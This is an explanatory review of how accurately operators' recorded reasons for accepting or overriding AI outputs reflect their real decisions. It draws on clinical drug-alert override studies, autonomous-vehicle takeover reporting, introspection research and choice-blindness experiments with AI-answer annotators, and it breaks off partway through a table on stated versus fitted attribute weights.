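# How accurate are the reasons operators record when they accept or override AI outputs?

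## What is recorded when a person accepts or overrides an AI output

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can change or stop, what an automated system proposes. Hospitals, government offices and carmakers use this arrangement, usually as a safeguard. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, say most regulators picture this person as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They think this view is too narrow, since people affect such systems in many other ways. The narrow view is the useful one for studying recorded reasons, because each reason belongs to one decision.

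An intervention is any act by which the operator determines what happens to an output. She can accept the output (let it stand), edit it, override it (act against it) or stop the system. When the output is a drug warning, a doctor accepts it by cancelling her prescription and overrides it by prescribing anyway.

In medicine, the long-studied case is drug warnings. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors there saw a warning when they ordered two interacting drugs, and if the interaction was moderately severe, they could override the warning only by picking a reason. In British immigration enforcement, a Home Office tool called IPIC recommends people for steps such as detention or removal, and a caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. Caseworkers must justify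 a rejection but not an acceptance, according to *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the campaign group Privacy International's summary of its 2025 complaint to the data protection regulator. When a driver takes over from Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a prompt offers the options Preference, Discomfort, Navigation and Critical. Since a software update in spring 2026, the prompt stays on the screen until the driver taps an option or records a voice note, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*.

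Human-in-the-loop arrangements differ in how much they leave to the operator. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a route planner. A driver may only be able to take or ignore a single route, may choose among several, or may work out a route with the planner through a series of questions and answers. It is easy to attach a reason to a yes or a no, but a long exchange with a language model may have no single moment of decision, and so no obvious point at which to record a reason.

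### The event log and the recorded reason

The event log automatically records what the system showed, what the operator did, who the operator was and when it happened. The recorded reason is the explanation the operator enters. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) separate the two in MedLog, a logging protocol they describe in *A global log for medical AI* and tried in four clinical deployments. Each time a person or program calls an AI model, MedLog creates a record with nine fields: a header with timestamps and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or claim concerned, the inputs, the model's internal working, the outputs, the outcomes, and user feedback. Software can fill in most of these automatically. A reason in the user's own words would go under feedback, if the user gives one.

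Logs can support what operators report. Intensive care clinicians in Bern complained of frequent alarms right after admission, and the MedLog researchers found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. But that count doesn't show why a particular clinician ignored a particular alarm.

California's 2018 rules required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report each year when and why their cars had left autonomous mode. The April 2026 rules drop those reports, according to a background paper for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must instead report cars stranded in traffic lanes, takeovers by test drivers after system failures, and hard braking on faster roads. The rules define hard braking as a loss of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres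 per second squared for at least half a second. Nobody has to describe such an event in words, which removes one source of distortion. But companies no longer have to report a smooth takeover without a system failure, such as when a test driver takes over because a cyclist looks unsteady.

Operators record reasons either as codes picked from a fixed menu or as free text that they type or dictate. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (PC CDS is patient-centred clinical decision support) that clinical systems may offer either or both, and that some ask for no reason. They gathered 150 override reasons from six health systems and software makers and found no standard vocabulary. Their taxonomy has six domains, including the patient's preferences, doubts about the evidence, and advice that is impractical to follow.

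Codes are easy to count, but they cover only the reasons that someone thought of beforehand. Free text can record any reason, if people write one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that people in two Saudi hospitals entered free text for under 0.5% of overridden warnings, and that about two thirds of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Electrek reports that some Tesla drivers tap an option at random to clear the screen.

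Who the reason is for also matters. *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions* describes doctors at US veterans' hospitals typing reasons to assure the pharmacist that they had considered the drug interaction. Teslarati reported that Tesla's earlier voice notes were optional and anonymous, and that their stated purpose was to improve the software. Neither practice was designed to settle who was at fault in an accident, but a reason recorded for one purpose can easily be used for another.

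### When the operator gives the reason

An operator can give a concurrent report, made while she is still deciding, for instance by thinking aloud as she reads a scan. She can also record her own judgment before the system's output appears, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) for tasks that are not urgent. This record provides a baseline but no reason. If her answer changes after she sees the output, the output probably contributed to the change.

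Override menus usually collect the reason just after the decision. Even when the software holds the order until the doctor picks a reason, the menu opens only after she has chosen to override.

After an incident, investigators may ask the clinician again for her reasons, weeks or months later. This is also a retrospective report, one given after the decision, but now she knows the outcome. Her account can then be shaped by hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it. Records made at the time offer some protection. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) presents an AI agent that records, at each stage, the evidence available and the probability it gave to each option, so that a reviewer can go through a missed diagnosis step by step. Such a record shows what information was available to the clinician, but not whether she looked at it.

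### Four tests of accuracy

"Was the reason accurate?" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Test | Question | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Were the facts stated in the reason true? | Independent records, such as medication histories, test results or sensor data |
| Follow-through | Did anyone carry out the action that the reason promised? | Later orders, results and notes, checked against a deadline |
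| Causal accuracy | Did the stated reason in fact lead the person to decide as she did? | Process evidence, meaning traces of how she decided (screens opened, time spent, gaze); her pattern over many cases; experiments that vary the supposed cause |
| Completeness | Does the reason include all the main influences on the decision? | Process evidence and experiments again, plus interviews and notes written for other purposes |

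How a recorded reason can be checked depends on what kind of statement it is. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found menus that mixed promises of later action, complaints that the warning was inaccurate, and referrals of the matter to someone else. A promise contains little factual content, so the main check is whether the operator kept it. A complaint about the warning can be checked against the facts, but it doesn't commit the operator to any later action.

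Causal accuracy is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the person would have done in other circumstances. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which three clinicians receive the same sound recommendation to start a heart failure drug. The first checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. The second overrides and refers the patient to a cardiologist, because he has never started anyone on the drug and does not trust himself to do it. The third accepts because she accepts 95% of what the system proposes. The log contains two acceptances and an override, but only the first clinician's entry reflects a judgement about whether the drug suits the patient. Singh and colleagues, who work for a company that builds on such data, concede that analysts do not observe the type of override directly and must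 infer it from patterns. Asking for a reason would help only if the second clinician were willing to write down that he lacked the skill.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* suggests deleting results from the patient's chart to see which findings an AI agent relied on. No one can rerun a doctor's past decision with one fact removed. Researchers can vary the facts across many doctors, or across many invented cases for one doctor, but this shows only how such decisions tend to go. The reviewer of a single record still has to infer which findings the doctor relied on.

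### One record, tested four ways

In an invented example, a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a urinary infection. Her doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. A warning appears, recommending a blood test of clotting time. According to the event log, the doctor overrides the warning four seconds later. She selects "Will monitor as recommended" from the menu of reasons. This option is worded as it is on the real menu in the Harvard-affiliated practices, where it was the most common choice. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists it among the usual reasons for overriding interaction warnings.

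Her entry is accurate almost by default, because it records little more than the system's recommendation to monitor, which a reviewer can confirm from the text of the warning. If she had chosen "Patient has already tolerated combination", a reviewer would have had a more substantial claim to check. Slight and colleagues checked that reason by asking whether five half-lives of the more recently started drug had passed (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug).

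To check whether the doctor kept the promise, the reviewer looks for the blood test. Slight and colleagues allowed three weeks for this test, so one done on day nine would count. In their sample, which they drew from the doctors who overrode most often, reviewers found the promised monitoring in only 43 of 121 cases. But a test would count even if the doctor had forgotten about it and the warfarin clinic had ordered it as part of its regular schedule. If the antibiotic course lasted seven days, a test on day twenty would also count, nearly two weeks after the last tablet.

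To test causal accuracy, the reviewer must ask whether the doctor would have cancelled the order if monitoring had been impossible. She took only four seconds and, according to the log, did not open the patient's earlier clotting results. If she also selects "Will monitor" for drug pairs that no blood test can monitor, she most likely picks it out of habit. This evidence does not prove the entry false, because a doctor who decided years ago to monitor every such patient could also respond in four seconds, and her entry would be true.

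This record's greatest weakness is that it is incomplete. Three things influenced the doctor: she knew the patient was allergic to the usual alternative, she had seen the same warning dozens of times without any harm resulting, and the waiting room was full. The allergy may be in the chart, but the other two influences will become known only if somebody asks the doctor, and perhaps not even then.

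She may well have been right to prescribe the antibiotic, since the patient had an infection and an allergy, and somebody did check the patient's blood. A decision can be sound even if the recorded reason played no part in it. A bad decision can also have an accurate recorded reason. Suppose a doctor gives nitroglycerin to a man taking sildenafil, sincerely counts on monitoring his blood pressure, and does monitor it. The doctor's reason could pass all four tests, but the prescription would still be a bad one because the two drugs together can make blood pressure fall sharply. Slight and colleagues assessed the decisions and the reasons separately. A panel first judged whether each drug combination was acceptable, and reviewers then searched the charts of only the acceptable ones to see whether the doctors had done what they promised.

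The warnings in that study came from fixed rules, so a reviewer can look up years later what a given rule would have displayed. A language model may word its advice differently each time, and its maker may replace it within months. A reviewer who reads "as recommended" in a record can find out what the model recommended only if the log keeps the prompt, the model version and the exact output, as MedLog provides.

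### What people want the record to settle

After something goes wrong, people may use the record to judge whether the operator's act contributed to the outcome (causal responsibility), whether she met the standards of her occupation (professional responsibility), whether the law makes her liable or punishable (legal responsibility), or whether she deserves blame (moral responsibility).

The event log helps a great deal in establishing what caused an outcome, but blame depends much more on why the operator acted and what she was able to do. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* ties accountability to what each party can know and control, and cites an American Medical Association proposal to share responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians. Operators may have less control than their formal powers suggest. According to the EDPS, Polish employment advisers had the formal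 power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

There are four main views of what a recorded reason is, and how much one can rely on it depends on which view one takes. The first is that people have little direct access to the causes of their decisions, so the operator infers a plausible reason much as an onlooker would. The second is that people can report their reasons accurately if someone asks them at the right time and about the right things. The third is that the form and the workload largely determine what the operator records, whatever she knows about herself. The fourth is that the recorded reason is a commitment the operator must answer for, whether or not it describes what moved her.

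## The view that people infer their reasons instead of observing them

On this view, an operator who explains an override is making a plausible guess about its cause. Psychologists call a sincere but wrong guess confabulation. To the operator, it probably feels like remembering.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case for this view, reviewing earlier experiments and adding a series of small new ones. In the best-known of the new experiments, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

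The stockings were identical, so no difference in quality could have guided the choice. But the effect of position is visible only across the group. Some people would have picked the rightmost pair anyway, and nobody can tell which of the 52 were influenced by its position.

In another of the experiments, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the relevant pairs doubled the share of students who gave the target answers (here "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. This makes it less likely that the general explanation is people overlooking dull details such as position. People also reported an influence where none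 was detectable. Of those who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

### The argument from outside observers

These errors show that people can be wrong about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson made the stronger argument that even correct reports don't come from inner observation. They reasoned that if a person could observe the causes of her own judgment, she should describe them better than an outsider who has only a summary of the situation. If the outsider does just as well, there is no need to assume the person observed anything, because both could be relying on the same common beliefs about why people do things.

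Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied whether the file said she was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee at her interview, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how much each of these five details had affected each rating. A separate group of observers never saw the file, but answered questions such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

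| Judgment about the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Readers were very accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence and very inaccurate about what influenced their other judgments. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this, because people in a culture share clear ideas about what should affect a judgment of intelligence, such as a good academic record, and much vaguer ideas about what should affect liking. Observers were accurate and inaccurate about the same judgments as the readers. Their guesses about intelligence correlated .98 with the true effects, so even the readers' accuracy about intelligence is no evidence that they observed their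 own reasons.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain themselves by applying causal theories they already hold. In their example, a man asked why he enjoyed a party says he liked the people there. He has probably asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that the people he most dislikes weren't at this one, and only that check gives him an advantage over an outsider.

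If this view is right, recorded reasons should be accurate when the textbook reason for a decision is also the real one. A doctor who cancels a prescription because the patient's kidneys are failing will say so, and a colleague would have guessed it. Recorded reasons should be inaccurate when people are influenced by things they don't think of as reasons, such as the order of options on a screen, the confident wording of an AI's advice, or the number of warnings they have already seen that day. Delay should make the records less accurate still, because people forget what was in front of them and may fill the gap with what they would expect to have been there. Pilots in one simulator study similarly remembered cues that had never been present.

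Nisbett and Wilson also propose crediting a person with awareness of an influence only if her report is more accurate than that of an observer given a general description of the case. A hospital could apply this test by asking a colleague to guess the doctor's reason for each of a hundred overrides from the chart and event log. If his guesses fit the process evidence as well as the doctors' own entries do, a reviewer learns nothing extra about causes from the entries. The entries could still be useful, for instance if they include a fact missing from the chart.

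### Objections to the argument

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, though they add that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the hidden influence was often only one cause among several. For example, "ocean-moon" may have brought Tide to mind only for students whose mothers used it, in which case "my mother uses Tide" would be a true but incomplete explanation.

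Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published the best-known reply in 1978. They objected, among other things, to the comparison between groups. The "true effect" of the spilled coffee is the difference between the average rating from women who read about it and the average from women who didn't. Each woman saw only one version, so she could know how she had arrived at her rating and still not know how she would have rated the same applicant without the coffee. Smith and Miller thought researchers should ask when people have access to their mental processes, instead of whether they have any.

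This objection defends the women's self-knowledge better than it defends the reliability of recorded reasons. A doctor who says she overrode a warning because the patient has tolerated the drug combination is also making a claim about a case she did not experience, in which the same patient lacks that history. If people are bad at such claims because they only ever see one version of events, and not because they lack self-knowledge, the reasons they record are still unreliable.

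Equal accuracy is also weak evidence that readers and observers used the same method. Two people can both know that it is raining, one from looking out the window and the other from the forecast. Nisbett and Wilson partly answer this by noting that readers and observers also made the same mistakes, which would be odd if the readers were really observing themselves and the observers were relying on popular theory. But their correlations compare group averages over only five details, and averaging removes any self-knowledge particular to one reader. A better test would compare each person's report with that person's pattern of choices, as Morris and colleagues did in 2025.

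*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings study, argues that sceptics wrongly fault the shoppers for not knowing the psychological causes of their decision process, because introspection is supposed to be about the process itself. On this account, a shopper might correctly report that she compared the fabrics and that the last pair felt best, without knowing that it felt best because it came last. This seems a fair defence of introspection, but it is little help to an investigator, who usually wants to know about the sort of cause that the shopper missed.

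The 1977 experiments show that people can give a fluent and sensible reason that omits a strong influence, even when asked within seconds. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the experiments don't establish that people never have access to their reasons. To show that, they write, researchers would have to interrupt people in mid-decision, tell them to attend to their thinking and coach them in describing it.

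### Choice blindness

The stockings study could not show that any particular person was confabulating. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. The experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained her choice. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a duplicate of the other face behind each picture and slid that over instead, so the participant was explaining a choice she hadn't made.

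Each of 120 people judged 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter made a swap in three of them. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. After the researchers dropped two people who saw through a clumsy swap, 354 swapped trials remained, and participants spotted 46 of them (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they caught no more than 27%. Including swaps that people said in later interviews they had noticed, the total was at most 26% of all swaps. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

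Some participants explained their choice by citing a feature that only the swapped-in face had, which could not have been why they chose the other one. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a smile when the swapped-in woman was not smiling. Many explanations were too general to assign to either face. Independent raters, who did not know which trials involved a swap, found that people explained swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the worrying possibility that ordinary explanations may be confabulated too. That doesn't follow from the data, since true and invented explanations can look alike, but it does mean that a reader can't identify a confabulated reason by these qualities.

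People also overestimate how likely they are to notice a swap. When the researchers described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% of them thought they would have spotted the swaps.

Other researchers have repeated the trick with many kinds of choices. Jarrett (2010), in *What do I want?*, describes a market stall where fewer than 20% of tasters realised that they had been given the jam they had just turned down, even when the flavours were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In an eyewitness experiment reported by Sauerland (2014) in *This is the person you selected*, 39.8% of participants had still not noticed by a later questionnaire that the person shown to them was not the one they had identified. *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026) examines the question in applied military contexts.

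### Annotators who judged AI answers

The closest experiment on people who oversee AI is in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Developers often train language models on the choices of annotators, who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Wu recruited 50 annotators online and had each of them compare 20 pairs of short answers from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. For ten of the pairs, the annotator then had to write a justification on a page that showed one answer, labeled as the one she had chosen. In four of those ten cases, it was the one she had rejected.

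That made 200 swapped trials. The annotators objected to 18 of them and let the other 182 (91%) pass. For 39 of the 50, all four swaps passed without objection. Wu then had all 200 justifications sorted by which answer they described.

| What the justification matched | Number (of 200) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator said the answer was not hers | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
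| The answer she had originally picked | 69 | Praise for extra detail about Columbus, which only the original answer contained |
| The swapped answer | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

These 42 cases are the clear confabulations. In one, an annotator had picked an answer that said people linked Lucifer with Venus because the planet shines in the morning sky. The page then showed her the rival answer, which said Lucifer is a planet and the brightest thing in the sky after the sun and moon. She praised it as specific and accurate, and repeated its error in her justification.

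Wu's headline figure of 91% overstates how much the result resembles confabulation. In 69 cases the annotator raised no objection but wrote about the answer she had originally chosen. Her reason may have accurately described her decision, even though it was attached to the wrong text. The 71 vague justifications can't be tested, because "good response" fits any answer someone might prefer. Menu entries such as "Will monitor as recommended" have the same problem.

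The sorting seems reasonably sound. Language models did the first classification without information on which swaps the annotators had caught. A manual check changed three borderline cases, and a further round with other models changed 13 more. The one reservation is that it is harder to tell which of two similar answers a sentence describes than whether someone has said "this isn't my answer," and Wu agrees that human raters should check a sample.

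The experiment's conditions limit how far the 91% applies to real oversight. Annotators chose with both answers on the screen but justified the choice with only one in view, so they could not compare the two. Wu notes that professional annotation platforms often keep both visible throughout. The texts were also short, unfamiliar and of no consequence to the people judging them, whereas a doctor prescribing for her own patient has much more to help her remember her reasons. The experiment is a better guide to high-volume review, where someone judges hundreds of brief outputs and explains each decision after the output has left the screen. Software that regenerated its answer after the reviewer decided but before she recorded her reason would accidentally put her in much the same position as the annotators.

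### Did they notice and keep quiet?

All these detection rates depend on participants saying they noticed a swap. Experimenters don't tell participants to watch for errors, because that would reveal the deception, so someone who notices a swap and says nothing looks the same as someone who noticed nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues at the University of Tübingen tried to tell the two apart in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) by measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise.

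In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer. On eight trials, the screen then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before they had to explain their choice. Participants reported 56% of the swaps straight away. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and gave them a sheet with all 30 pairs of photographs. Participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs, including 83% of those they had not reported, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils had widened on swapped trials by about the same amount whether or not they reported the swap.

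Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the pictures in front of them. People who had reported only some of the swaps often said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the program had a fault. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained why she had chosen it.

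The second experiment had 23 participants and used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as Johansson and colleagues had. Participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards identified only 29% of those they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues, who call their evidence conclusive, estimate from both experiments combined that participants noticed about two thirds of the swaps they did not report.

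The evidence that people knew about the swaps and kept quiet is strong for the photographs. It rests mainly on what people could identify afterwards, because the pupil results are more open to dispute. In the first experiment, only 16 usable trials, from 11 people, were swaps that nobody reported at the time or later, and the pupil widening on these was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, pupils did widen on such trials, but pupils also widen with mental effort. Pärnamets and colleagues had seen the same response to unreported swaps in 2023 and took it as a sign of extra effort in people who were unaware of any swap. The evidence is therefore much weaker for faces, which the original experiment used.

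These results also don't show that Wu's annotators noticed the swaps. The Tübingen participants reported more than half the swaps immediately, compared with 9% in Wu's experiment, so the two situations clearly differed, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation as a report if it clearly referred to the original choice, while Wu required annotators to say that the answer was not their own. If all 69 justifications that matched the original answer had counted, Wu's rate would have been 87 in 200, or 44%. Nine of Wu's annotators also never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end.

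Whether people report a swap depends partly on whom they expect to be at fault. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) staged a fake Windows error partway through a face-choosing task and had an actor fix it. Of those who watched him bungle the repair, 44% reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those who saw him fix it confidently. The difference had faded by the last swap. In a later online version with 442 people, a welcome message that made the research team seem inexperienced had a similar but smaller effect. People who saw that message also raised slightly more false alarms, which suggests that they had become more willing to report a mismatch, not just better at noticing one.

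Marchant and colleagues collected reasons with a menu, much as clinical software does. The options were mouth, eyes, nose, shape, proportions, accessories and "I chose the other card". Although the last option was available on every trial, participants in the first experiment reported only about one swap in five. An operator who trusts her software more than her memory might well not use such an option either.

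Some findings fit badly with the idea that people notice the swaps but keep quiet. If politeness explained the silence, people who are generally eager to please should report fewer swaps. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* tested this and found no support for it, in line with earlier experiments. People may also partly notice a swap. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, many people accepted altered versions of their own political answers without complaint but expressed less confidence in them than in their unaltered answers. The researchers call this unconscious detection, but it could equally be a doubt too faint to be worth mentioning.

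### Two explanations, one log entry

Which explanation is right matters for a theory of self-knowledge. If participants fail to notice, people can lose track of a choice within seconds and sincerely explain its opposite, as one would expect if they build their reasons from whatever is in front of them. If participants notice and play along, they know what they chose, and their explanations are a kind of cooperation with the experimenter. Those explanations aren't sincere, so "confabulation" is the wrong word for them.

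Neither result would settle the question Nisbett and Wilson raised, because knowing what one chose is different from knowing why. A woman who objects at once that she picked the other photograph may still be wrong about what drew her to it, and one who forgets her choice may have understood her reasons when she made it. Choice blindness shows that people can invent convincing reasons for a choice they didn't make, but the swaps can't measure how often people invent reasons for choices they did make.

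The log may look the same whether or not a reviewer believes the reason she records. Suppose she prefers draft A, but the software files draft B by mistake and shows B above the reason box. She types "clear list of steps". She may sincerely believe she chose B, or she may assume she clicked the wrong button and write something to get to the next case. The entry is false in both cases, and its form won't reveal that. In Wu's experiment, the justifications for unnoticed swaps matched the genuine ones in length and in the time they took. Wu therefore considers the distinction unimportant for training AI models, since the same wrong label goes into the data.

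The remedies differ, however. A reviewer who loses track of her choice needs to see both drafts, with her selection marked, while she writes her reason. One who notices the error but says nothing needs a quick way to report it and some grounds to think the system might be at fault rather than her. Someone who has both drafts and asks her soon afterwards may also be able to learn the truth, as the Tübingen researchers did for most of the photographs but far fewer of the faces.

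An auditor could also compare each reason with the text it is supposed to explain. In Wu's experiment, a perfect check would have caught the 69 swaps where the annotator described her original answer, nearly four times as many as the annotators reported themselves. It would have missed the 42 where she described the substituted answer. The check works only on free-text reasons that mention something specific, and only if the log has kept both answers word for word.

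## The view that people can report their reasons if asked in the right way

Nisbett and Wilson left open whether people could report their reasons if researchers asked them while they were deciding. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people often can. In their account, a person can accurately report what she was attending to if she still remembers it and is asked only for that memory. They attributed most errors to questions about things she never attended to, which she can answer only by guessing.

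### What passes through working memory

The theory starts from working memory, the small store of information a person is using at the moment. Ericsson and Simon put its capacity at perhaps four items. She can put into words whatever is in it. Moving a new item into long-term memory takes about eight to ten seconds of processing, and if she turns to something else, she may forget the other items within seconds.

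Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can report that she reached 315 on the way to 765, but not how she knew that seven fives are thirty-five, because that answer simply came to her. Ericsson and Simon think that recognising a face or a familiar pattern works the same way, with only the result entering working memory.

Practice has a similar effect. In one experiment they cite, people learned pairs of words using linking words from earlier lists. Those who practised for ten extra rounds reported fewer of the links afterwards. An experienced doctor may therefore have less to report about a routine override than a trainee would. If she dismissed the warning in four seconds because she recognised the situation, that may be the most accurate reason she can record.

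Expertise doesn't always have this effect. Ericsson and Simon (1998) point out in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* that chess experts who think aloud about unfamiliar positions voice plans, evaluations and comparisons of moves. The effect probably depends on whether the expert has to work the problem out or has met it many times before.

When people report their thoughts as they go, the reports fit their behaviour closely. In a card-sorting experiment, people stated their rule before placing each card, and they followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, the task was easy to describe, and someone who has just announced a rule has an obvious motive to follow it.

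The reports can still be incomplete. In a classic problem-solving experiment, the experimenter gave people a hint without drawing attention to it. Those who said the solution came in a single step did not remember the hint, while everyone who described several steps mentioned it. Ericsson and Simon agree with the psychologist Karl Duncker that such a report is reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. So even on this optimistic view, a recorded reason can be causally accurate but incomplete.

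### Thinking aloud and answering "why"

Thinking aloud, in Ericsson and Simon's sense, means saying whatever comes to mind while concentrating on the task. A person multiplying 24 by 36 might say "carry the 2", then "one forty four", then "seven twenty". She isn't talking to anyone or trying to be clear.

A person who explains herself must also turn these fragments into sentences that a listener can follow, fill the gaps, and find reasons for steps she took without any. Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes people towards orderly methods, because those are easier to explain.

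Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, tested the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining one's thoughts by pooling 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (r = −.03, where zero means no effect). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. Every kind of speaking tended to slow people down.

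An unchanged performance score doesn't prove that the thinking was unchanged, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review that accepts the overall result, adds that the effect may vary with the task. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of doctors who thought aloud while a researcher listened by telephone, acknowledges that having an audience could lead the doctors to give more presentable answers.

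The finding about explanations matters more for recorded reasons. A form that requires an explanation before the operator commits to a decision may well improve that decision, which could be a good reason to have the form. But the explanation then describes a decision that the form helped to shape, so a reviewer can't use it to learn how she would have decided without the form.

### How the question affects the answer

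Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of finding out whether someone solved a problem by way of an intermediate goal. Adapted to a doctor who has overridden a drug warning, they look like this:

| Prompt | Reply | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you consider kidney function?" | "Yes" | Little, since she could say yes without remembering anything |
| "Did you consider any test results? Which?" | "Yes, kidney function" | More, though the question has told her what sort of answer to give |
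| "Tell me what you remember thinking" | "Her creatinine was fine last week, so..." | Most, since nothing in the question supplied the detail |

A menu of coded reasons is close to the top row. Ericsson and Simon warn that fixed options may not match how the person was thinking, and that her answer won't show the mismatch. If no option fits, she has to work out which is closest, and the record will look the same as if she had remembered her reason.

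Pressing for an answer can also produce a false one. In an experiment from the 1960s, a boy learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. The experimenters pressed him, and he gave a wrong description. A compulsory reason box with no "I don't know" option puts the same pressure on operators.

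Ericsson and Simon also distrust general questions, such as "How did you do these tasks?", asked after a long series of trials. People may answer from memory of only a few trials, or from their ideas about how such tasks should be done. Questions about imaginary cases are worse, because people have no memory of them to draw on.

Much of Ericsson and Simon's answer to Nisbett and Wilson follows from this and matches Smith and Miller's objection about comparisons between groups. The answer makes the 1977 results compatible with Ericsson and Simon's theory, but it doesn't show that better questions would have produced better answers. Ericsson and Simon admit they can only speculate about what those participants had paid attention to.

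The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If the shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings never paid attention to position, Ericsson and Simon would also expect them to be unable to report its influence, however well anyone phrased the question. The two sides disagree mainly about how many of the important influences on a decision the person pays attention to. To settle that for a given kind of decision, researchers need to know what influenced people and compare it with what they report.

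### Stated weights against fitted weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues made this comparison for choices in which people weigh several features against each other, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Their five studies included 1,144 people from the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

Each chooser made 100 choices between two options described in a table of nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, they were real films rated on qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Choosers had to wait seven seconds before answering. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that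 they would have to report on it.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute (the stated weights). The researchers then used a computer model to find the weights that best reproduced each person's 100 choices (the fitted weights).

Suppose an invented renter chooses between homes with only four attributes.

| Attribute | Stated weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
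| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Quiet street | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Garden | 0.0 | 0.1 |

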